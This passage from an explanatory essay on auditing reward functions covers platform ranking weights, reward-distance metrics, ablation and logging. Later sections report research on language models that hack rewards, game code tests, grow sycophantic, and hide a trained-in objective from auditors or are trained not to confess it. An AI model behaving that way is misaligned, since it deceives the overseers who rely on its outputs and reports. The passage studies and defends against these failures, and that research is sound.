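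The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former employee, and reached the public through a consortium of news organisations. They contain details that companies rarely publish, such as the actual points, the worry about falling engagement that led to them, and a warning written before the outcome was known. Gizmodo published some of the documents and called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". They include a presentation from May 2018 in which an employee asked, "Is Ranking Good?" Gizmodo remarks that very few people seemed to understand the system.

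The fragments leave out what an auditor would need to check the story. A list of points doesn't include the models that predicted the interactions, and an internal finding about angry reactions doesn't show what the feed would have contained under other weights. Readers also can't tell which experiments are missing. A Facebook spokesman said that the company had tested several versions of the ranking before launch and done significant research. That may well be true, but readers can't judge the quality of that research from the documents alone.

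### What X has published about its ranking

Facebook's weights leaked, but Twitter published its own on 31 March 2023, along with much of the code behind its recommendations. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a first for a major platform. He also pointed out that the weights weren't in the code. Engineers adjust them often and store them separately, so Twitter had to publish them in another file, which it had already updated once by the time he wrote.

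Twitter's 2023 code release left out the trained models and the user data used to train them, because publishing either would have violated users' privacy. It also omitted most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking tweets. Without the models, nobody could work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. Narayanan used the boost for paying subscribers to show how little one can learn from a number in the code. The code multiplied the scores of subscribers' tweets by two to four, but their reach might have grown by a smaller or larger factor, depending on the tweet and the reader, and only an experiment inside the company could have measured the effect.

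The next release, in January 2026, contained less information in some respects. X had replaced much of the older system with a large neural network similar to its Grok language model, and it withheld the weights "for security reasons", as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported. X also left out the trained model and any description of the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency and that people could not really use it to audit the system. In May the company added a small pre-trained version of the model, which outsiders could run, but it was far smaller than a production system would need.

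On 13 August 2026, X published the weights again, along with the code that trains and runs the ranking model. The table compares some of these weights with those from 2023. The 2023 figures come from *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics) and *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (Landian News), and the 2026 figures from *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

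| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 5 |
| Negative feedback (in 2026, "not interested") | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The largest positive weight among the familiar actions in 2026 is 20, for copying a link to the post. In the table, the weight on replies falls to less than a fifth of its earlier value. But the old and new weights multiply predictions from different models, so if the new model gives replies higher probabilities, their effective weight will have fallen by less.

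Readers made a simpler mistake within a day of the release. They divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and announced that one report cancels out 468 likes. On 14 August, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports it has received. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 2 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.005. The obvious reading was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, even though the formula was public and had only one line of arithmetic.

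The terms of the 2023 formula were already predicted probabilities, but a researcher mistakenly told Engadget that the 2023 system had added up actual likes and shares and that predictions were new in 2026.

The sum is also only part of the ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions and five adjustments that follow the sum. One adjustment keeps a prolific author from filling the feed by leaving the first post's score unchanged, then reducing the second to 62.5 per cent and the third to 43.75 per cent, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Another multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. So if a friend's third post scores 1.0 and a stranger's only post scores 0.6 before these adjustments, the stranger's post ranks higher, with 0.45 against about 0.44. For original posts by people who follow the reader back, the weight on replies rises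 from 5 to 20. An auditor who had only the table of weights would get all of these cases wrong.

X's head of product says the company now wants people to audit and criticise its algorithm. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X gave outside researchers early access before the release, and that they managed to train and run the scoring model themselves. This is a real advance on January, but the example data are synthetic, so a model trained on them has learned nothing about how people on X behave. Some settings also depend on which experimental group a user belongs to. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that X has withheld the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post will break the rules, to make them harder to evade.

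### Asking users what they wanted to see

Researchers who can't change a platform's weights can still compare its feed with another one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). They studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023, a month before Twitter published its formula. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

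The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference into the chance that a random ranked tweet gets a higher rating than a random chronological one, assuming ratings are normally distributed with the same spread in both timelines. A value of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

| Rating | Difference | Chance that the ranked tweet is higher |
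|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 | 63% |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 | 70% |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 | 58% |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | 57% |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's view of political opponents afterwards | −0.17 | 45% |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 | 45% |

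The difference in anger is substantial, but users' preferences are closer to even. They slightly favoured the algorithm's choices over all tweets, but liked its political choices less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so it was the better product by the company's measure. As with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for GPT-4o, the tests measured much the same thing that the system was designed to increase.

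Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data and corrected for testing 26 outcomes. Contrary to one prediction, readers reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious with the algorithm, as well as happier. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, on the theory that Twitter would want people to come back. They also had GPT-4 rate the tweets to check the participants' judgements, and the results were similar.

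They then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about twenty per person, by picking the ten each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from leaving out tweets by the other political side, and the hostility removed was mostly aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is also a proxy, and ranking by it could leave them seeing mostly tweets from people who agree with them. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. Both analyses were exploratory, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of the tweets they drew on.

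The participants were online survey workers, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured them at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the angrier feed had lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

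A newer study suggests that the mismatch persisted after Twitter became X and probably changed its algorithm. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 users of X about their personal values with a standard scale of 19 values such as humility and hedonism. They compared each person's answers with the posts in two feeds, one from accounts the person followed and one chosen by the algorithm. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithm's feed. The researchers attribute this to engagement, since people are more likely to respond to posts they disagree with (Stanford University, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). They acknowledge that their remedy, a browser extension that reorders the feed by the user's stated values, carries the same risk of an echo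 chamber.

### Post-mortems, leaks and outside experiments

A company's own post-mortem can be the most informative of these sources, since its investigators have the reward, the training logs and the means to retrain. OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit from a word to a personality to a single reward signal, and no outsider could have traced it past the personality. But the company also decides which incidents to explain and how much evidence to show. Users had already noticed both incidents that OpenAI wrote about. OpenAI published most of its figures in the goblin report, which concerns a habit that embarrassed it very little. It published no figures that would let a reader compare the causes of the sycophancy, which may have harmed some users.

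Leaked documents are better evidence of what people knew and when. The Facebook employee who worried about controversial posts wrote before the outcome was clear and with no thought of publication, whereas the GPT-4o testers' unease is known only from an account written after the rollback. But leaks are much weaker evidence of causes, because somebody chose which documents to copy, journalists chose which to report, and the data behind them stayed at the company.

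Unlike the other two reports, the experiment by Milli and colleagues had a comparison group, a plan fixed in advance, and data and code that anyone can check. It shows that Twitter's ranking as a whole selected angrier tweets than a chronological feed would have. But because the two timelines differed in everything the ranking system did, the experiment can't show how much of that anger, if any, came from the weight of 27 on replies, or whether lowering the weight to 5 has helped.

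The August 2026 release makes that last question easier to ask. Researchers could recompute a feed with the reply weight at 27 and at 5, and ask users which posts they would rather have seen. They would need the model's real predictions for those users, which only X has. X could run the experiment itself by giving two random groups different weights and asking both what they thought of the posts. Counting their replies instead would repeat the original problem of treating a reply as a sign that the user valued the post.

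## What an audit before release can measure

The sanity checks that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards need only a formula and some arithmetic. Other methods need sample data, people's judgements, access to a model's internals or new training runs.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | Two reward functions and sample transitions | A number that is zero if they are equivalent |
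| Agreement with rankings | Recorded runs in an order chosen by a person | A score from −1 to 1 |
| Ablation | Many new training runs | The change in behaviour when a term is removed |
| Logs per reward term | One training run | Each term's share of every score |
| Saliency and counterfactual tests | A learned reward | The inputs that change its output |
| Adversarial search | A reward model's internals and a training run | Exploits, and a detector for them |
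| Sampled audits | A slower, stronger checker | Errors that the cheap check missed |

### Distances between reward functions

Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading, because scaling and shaping can change every number without changing the ranking of policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes these differences before it compares anything. It doesn't require any training. In the first step, EPIC replaces the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

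$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by 3 points, it also lowers their average by 3, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, which ignores scale, and converts it to a distance of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

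Suppose a car is either on a ramp or on the motorway, and the discount factor is 0.5. Reward A gives a point for each merge. Reward B doubles A and adds shaping with a potential of 4 on the motorway. Reward C gives a point for every step that ends on the motorway.

| Move | A | B | C | A adjusted | B adjusted | C adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp to ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
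| Ramp to motorway | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Motorway to ramp | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Motorway to motorway | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

After adjustment, B is exactly twice A, so their distance is 0 even though they look unrelated. A and C have a correlation of only 0.45 and a distance of 0.53, despite looking similar. The difference between A and C matters because a car trained on A can earn more reward by leaving the motorway and merging again.

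These figures weight all four moves equally. If the second step uses only data from cars on the ramp, the distance between A and C falls to 0, because the two rewards agree on everything that can happen there.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. In their maze, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, which it rewards more than the real one. They measured the distance of Mirage and several learned rewards from the true reward, using data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two.

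| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixed data | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

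EPIC ranked the three learned rewards in the same order on all three datasets. Policies trained on Mirage did worst of all, but EPIC failed to distinguish Mirage from the true reward on the expert's data because the expert never went near the false goal. It distinguished them on the mixed data because those data included both runs that got round the wall and runs that strayed.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a designer can lose by optimising one reward in place of another:

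$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

$K$ is at least the largest ratio of how often the best policies make a move to how often that move occurs in the data. If every reward is 1 or −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. A distance of 0.01 then limits the loss to 16 points if the data match the best policies' behaviour. If those policies make some move ten times as often as it occurs in the data, the limit is at least 160 of a possible 200 points, which offers little reassurance.

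Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from the same idea but take the environment's probabilities into account. Their method has three steps. A common version of the first replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

which averages over the possible outcomes of the action and uses the value function $V^\pi$ of some fixed policy, such as a random one, to remove shaping. The second step divides the result by its overall size, and the third measures the distance between the two results.

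In the earlier example of a car edging into a gap, both rewards average 2 for edging in and give 1 for waiting in the simulator. Subtracting the random policy's value of 1.5 leaves 0.5 for edging in and −0.5 for waiting under either reward, so averaging makes the distance between the two rewards 0.

On the road, where drivers rarely make room, the reward given only when they do averages 0.4 for edging in, and its adjusted values become −0.3 and 0.3. The other reward is the same whether or not they make room, so its adjusted values are still 0.5 and −0.5. Dividing each reward's values by their size makes the two rewards opposites, at a distance of 2, the largest possible. The two formulas are therefore either identical or opposite, depending on how other drivers behave. EPIC is designed to leave out the probabilities of that behaviour.

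A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In tasks with finitely many states and actions, it also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues tested 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Seemingly minor choices had a larger effect. The correlation fell to 0.052 when they kept EPIC's first step but changed how the later steps measure size and distance.

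In larger environments, an auditor can only estimate the distance from samples. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for the reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. These are in the right order, so an auditor can use the method to find which of several edits changed a reward most. To set a pass threshold, the auditor would first have to calibrate the method on rewards known to be equivalent.

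EPIC's first step pairs up states at random, which can produce physically impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on inputs like these, which are unlike its training data. All these distances also require a second reward function. An auditor reviewing an edit can use the version before it, but the distance between the two versions doesn't show which is better.

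### Agreement with a person's ranking

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward function with human preferences. A person ranks some recorded runs, the auditor ranks the same runs by their return under the reward function, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs of runs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

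In the driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank staying parked higher. The two rankings of these four options then agree on five of six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient gives every disagreement the same weight. It would also be 0.67 if the only mistake were ranking the risky policy above the safe trip. It also depends on which runs are compared. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, so if the other ten runs caused no disagreement, the same mistake about risk would lower the coefficient only to 0.97. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs with clearly different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water game from the earlier study of designers, coefficients from 12 runs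 closely tracked those from 1,200.

They then asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for this game. Participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so the coefficient already contained information about the right answer. A real expert may be inconsistent or wrong, and ranking runs takes time that the study did not count.

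*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Another 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, using preferences that one of the researchers had given by hand. All 11 could see the returns of the runs, and six also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on those six people's rewards reached the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

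The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The standard error for the group of five was 20 percentage points, which is only possible if one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four participants' rewards hardly ever worked. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

### Ablation and its cost

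Neither distances nor rankings can show what a training algorithm will do with a reward. An ablation can, but it is expensive, because the results of identical training runs vary. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives the standard formula for the number of runs needed for each version of the reward:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

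$\Delta$ is the difference the auditor wants to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. At that level of variation, detecting a 5-point effect takes 16 runs per version, a 3-point effect takes 44, and a 2-point effect takes about 100. Most of the ablations in the earlier sections reported effects of this size from far fewer runs.

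In a sound ablation, the auditor first chooses which behaviours to measure and the smallest effect that matters. The auditor then trains policies on the full reward and on the reward without the term being tested, using the same data, algorithm and number of seeds. Removing a term can change the reward's scale, so the comparison needs a control for scale, like the one in *RHYVE*. Designers tune a reward and an algorithm together, so the comparison is worth repeating with different algorithm settings.

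Removing one term at a time can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a penalty for hard braking and a penalty for small gaps both discourage tailgating. The car tailgates 2 per cent of the time with both penalties, 3 per cent with either one alone and 40 per cent with neither. A designer who tested each removal separately could conclude that neither penalty matters much, remove both and make the car dangerous. In OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, changes that looked harmless separately also caused trouble together.

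For a reward with five terms, removing one term at a time gives six versions, including the full reward, or 96 runs at 16 seeds each. Removing every pair as well raises this to 256. A factorial design needs fewer runs. The auditor trains once with each of the 32 combinations of terms, so each term is present in 16 runs and absent from the other 16, and all five average effects can be estimated from the same 32 runs. Detecting an interaction between two terms takes four times as many runs, or 128, if the interaction is the same size as an average effect. These averages cover many versions of the reward that nobody would use, so the auditor should still compare the final candidate directly with its nearest alternatives. For a large language model, even 32 full training runs may be infeasible.

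### Logs for each reward term

Logs take much less extra work to collect, since they come from a training run that the developer needs anyway. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of several terms. Its total reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, because gains on secondary terms, such as the cost of its searches, offset the decline. Logging each term separately would show this.

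Verma recommends recording every reward term for each answer, along with the answer's full text, any tool calls and parsing errors, and the versions of the reward code and parser. Keeping the full text matters most for redefined features. If a designer changes how the reward measures "supported by evidence", an auditor can apply both definitions to the stored answers and find where the results differ. But the log contains only what the policy did, so the auditor can't use it to determine what the policy would have learned under the old definition.

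### Looking inside a learned reward

A learned reward has no list of terms to read. Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers and count how often it prefers the better one, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this accuracy may not match performance in use. Suppose 1 answer in 100 gets a score that is far too high. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs include such an answer, so test accuracy could still be very high. But if a developer uses the model to pick the highest-scoring of 100 answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them has an inflated score, and the developer will probably end up with that answer.

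*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) was an early attempt to examine how learned reward functions work internally. It used saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect the output. In a small grid game, a player earns a point for reaching a goal square. The map suggested that the learned reward largely ignored the picture from before the move, which was needed to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that it had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible, since the player covers the goal on reaching it.

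"Understanding Learned Reward Functions" tested a learned reward on artificial images. With the goal erased, the reward was about 1, even though there was no goal to reach. With a second goal added and the player on one of the two, it was about 0. In the Atari game Seaquest, the saliency map highlighted the score display, so the learned reward depended mostly on changes in the score.

Neither fault reliably led to bad behaviour. In a version of the grid game with two goals, the learned reward gave incorrect values, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Without the score display in Seaquest, the learned reward became noisy but still trained a fairly good player. Saliency maps can therefore reveal faults that do little harm to the trained policy. But if the grid contained an object that destroyed all goals, a policy trained on the grid game's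 learned reward would go straight to it.

### Training a model to find the exploits

Saliency maps depend on a person noticing something odd. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with two networks. The Hacker, a language model, learns to write answers that score highly on a fixed reward model. The Auditor learns to distinguish those answers from good ones using the reward model's internal signals, and the Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects its answers.

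Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the researchers needed a rule for labelling exploits. They look for answers that score higher than the one people preferred but differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way inside the reward model. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, which is 2 more than the preferred one. If the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in nearly the same direction as the preferred answer does (a similarity of 0.9), its suspicion score is (1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2. With a similarity of 0.1, it is 1.8.

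In a second stage, developers train an ordinary model and multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test checks whether a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the exploits | Training with the Auditor |
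|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Two other models gave similar results. Helpfulness in the sycophancy test was only slightly lower, at 78.6 compared with 79.2 after ordinary training. But code gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. These scores measure how well the Auditor improves training. They don't show what share of exploits it detects, which anyone using it for an audit would want to know before relying on it.

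The multiplication can also increase the reward for a detected exploit. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so an exploit's score may be negative, and multiplying a score of −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2. Subtracting a constant from all the scores, which is harmless when the policy writes one answer per prompt, could therefore change the effect of the Auditor's correction.

Beigi and colleagues also found that a Hacker trained only to game code became 22.5 per cent more sycophantic. An audit limited to the task on which a model learned to cheat would miss this.

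### Checking a share of the outputs

When a program scores outputs, developers often have a stronger check, such as a full test suite, that is too resource-intensive to run on every output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, investigated which outputs should get it. They trained a model with GRPO on programming problems. When training began, 24.2 per cent of the model's answers were hacks that passed the weaker check but failed the real tests. They could run the stronger check on about a third of the passing answers.

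GRPO rewards an answer relative to others in its group, so a hack has more influence when few other answers pass. In a group of 16, a passing answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one, but about 0.56 if 12 answers pass. Li and colleagues therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first. Hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36 to 52 per cent of answers were still hacks late in training. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks.

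The size of the penalty for caught hacks also mattered. Answers in this task earned 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for failing. Suppose a group has four caught hacks and 12 failures. If the hacks get the failing score, all 16 scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Giving the hacks −2.5 instead makes the model less likely to produce them.

Targeting is a good way to suppress hacking, but it doesn't reliably show how common hacking is, because the checked groups aren't typical. Measuring that takes a large random sample. If 1 output in 1,000 is a hack, a random sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of containing one. Li and colleagues also assume that the stronger check is reliable. Auditors should test that assumption when the checker is another language model, since the judge in *PROBE* matched human labels less than 40 per cent of the time.

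### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditors can also investigate the trained model instead of the reward function. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and they all found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find it.

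This suggests that access matters, though with only four teams, skill or luck could explain part of the difference. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which credits this exercise with introducing the alignment audit, proposes training the model to report its own objectives. This method needs neither the training data nor the model's internal signals.

*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the idea on a larger scale, using an AI agent to investigate 56 models that each have a hidden behaviour. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped. Several tools that worked well when tested alone did not help the agent, so a tool that scores well may not improve an audit.

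Auditors found behaviours learned from synthetic documents more easily than behaviours learned from demonstrations, and training the models not to confess made them harder to audit. Researchers had planted all these behaviours, so they knew what counted as success, but an auditor of a new system doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

### Whether to audit the reward or the behaviour

Alex Turner argued in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a trained system need not pursue its reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but the finished policy may not represent the reward function at all. On this view, an auditor can learn what training could have reinforced by reading the reward function, but has to observe the trained system's behaviour to find out what was actually reinforced.

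The maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues is good evidence that a policy can't be judged by its reward function alone. The rewards learned from demonstrations were far from the true reward, and new policies trained on them failed. But the method also trains a policy alongside each reward, and those two policies, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. An auditor who judged them by their reward functions would have rejected both. In the grid game, training on a badly wrong reward also produced a good player. Jose and Stastny found that models trained with identical rewards but different prompts behaved differently afterwards.

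Auditing the reward can reveal problems that behaviour tests miss because nobody thought to test for them. OpenAI's release evaluations of GPT-4o, for example, missed its sycophancy because they did not track it. In a simple example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks A first, B second and C third, but the learned reward ranks C above B. As long as A is available, the system chooses it and passes every test. If A becomes unavailable after release, the system chooses C, the user's last choice. Comparing the reward with the user's preferences before release would reveal the mistake.

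Michaud and colleagues add that a goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a passenger being driven to an airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns but can predict the destination. If systems become more capable while people's goals stay about as complex, reading the reward may become easier relative to understanding the policy. This advantage is smaller for large language models because their reward models are themselves large networks.

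Mirage is evidence against both kinds of audit when the auditor relies on ordinary data. Neither the behaviour in the expert's runs nor an EPIC comparison of the rewards on those runs revealed the false goal. Training then produced policies that did badly on the true reward, presumably because they had found the false goal. Turner's argument implies that the effect of a flaw in the reward depends on what the system tries during training, so a flaw that typical behaviour doesn't touch isn't necessarily safe.

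Before training, there is no behaviour to test, so an auditor can only examine the reward. Before release, tests on the finished model give more direct evidence of what it will do than examining the reward does. The tests have to be repeated if the developer trains the model further, because a flaw in the reward that did no harm in one run may cause harm in the next. An auditor can also use flaws in the reward to design the behaviour tests. For example, Michaud and colleagues found that their learned reward gave points for the absence of a goal. The next test would be to put a goal-destroying object in the grid and see whether the trained player goes to it.

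## Documentation, monitoring and law after release

Navigation apps once sent so many drivers along a short cut through Los Gatos, a town in California, that the town's streets jammed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to show how a system can change the conditions it works in. Testing the apps on existing traffic would not have revealed the problem, because the short cut was presumably quick until enough people took it.

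Releasing a system also changes the data it learns from. MovieLens, a film recommendation site that University of Minnesota researchers have run since 1997, learns from its users' ratings. People rate only films that they have watched and that the site shows them, and the site influences both. The site records when someone rated a film but not when they watched it, so the researchers can't easily tell whether a recommendation had any effect. Release also affects people whom the reward leaves out, such as the residents of Los Gatos.

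### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback in their white paper. In control feedback, a system follows a fixed rule to react to what it observes, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace in a cold room. Behavioural feedback changes the rule, as when a smart thermostat checks how steady the temperature has been and adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace. In exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, the system changes its surroundings in ways that its designers left out of the task. For example, if many homes install smart thermostats, the electrical load of a whole town can shift.

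An auditor can test control feedback before release, since the rule is fixed. With behavioural feedback, those tests go out of date because each update produces a new policy. Exo-feedback may not appear in any test, since producing it can take thousands of homes or cars. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* also counts retraining by engineers as behavioural feedback. A chatbot whose parameters never change during a conversation therefore still has behavioural feedback if the developer trains the next version on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

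An auditor needs old records to tell whether a change in behaviour after release comes from the policy or its surroundings. Suppose the merging car starts to hesitate on the ramp after a year. If someone saved a few thousand situations from the first month, along with the choices the policy made, the auditor can run the current policy on them. If it makes the same choices, the traffic has probably changed. If it now hesitates where it used to go, an update changed the policy, and the auditor can use a dated list of updates to narrow down which one.

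### What a Reward Report contains

A Reward Report is a form in six parts that designers complete before release and revise afterwards.

| Part | What the designers write down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, whom to contact, and the dates when this reward is in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal; the performance metrics in the reward; the oversight metrics that people watch but leave out of the reward; known cases of reward hacking |
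| Institutional interface | Whose job the system takes over, whom else it affects, and how those people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How they chose and scaled the reward's terms, how they measure each one, which algorithm and data they use, and any engineering tricks with a large effect |
| Evaluation | Tests before release, comparisons with other specifications, and how far the results apply to the deployed system |
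| Maintenance | How often to revisit the report, which events trigger a review, and a change log with dates and reasons |

All four design tools fit in the implementation part or the list of metrics. Designers describe scaling when they explain how they combined the terms, and an added term belongs among the performance metrics. A redefined feature should appear under measurement, where designers state whether their methods have stayed consistent over time. The choices behind behaviour cloning would go under data flow, where designers say whether they filtered or reweighted the data.

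The form has no entry for effective weights. Designers would list GRPO's division by the standard deviation as an engineering trick only if they knew that it mattered.

The change log is the main difference from a model card, which summarizes how one trained model performs at one time. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) argues that model cards would be practically useless for explaining BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combines several models. One of its classifiers detects users who are trying to provoke it. That classifier depends on user feedback, ratings by paid workers and a separate set of safety classifiers, so separate cards for each component would not show how the components affect one another.

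### The report on BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and planned to improve it with feedback from its users. Gilbert and colleagues compiled a Reward Report from Meta's papers, model card and code, with help from the team that built the chatbot, so they had more information than most outsiders would.

To measure how well BlenderBot 3 performed, Meta let users give each message a thumbs up or down. Users who gave a thumbs down then chose a complaint, such as "off topic" or "rude". Classifiers judged whether a message was safe and whether it touched on a sensitive subject. Before release, 46.4 per cent of paid workers rated the largest version of BlenderBot 3 as knowledgeable, compared with 22.9 per cent for BlenderBot 2.

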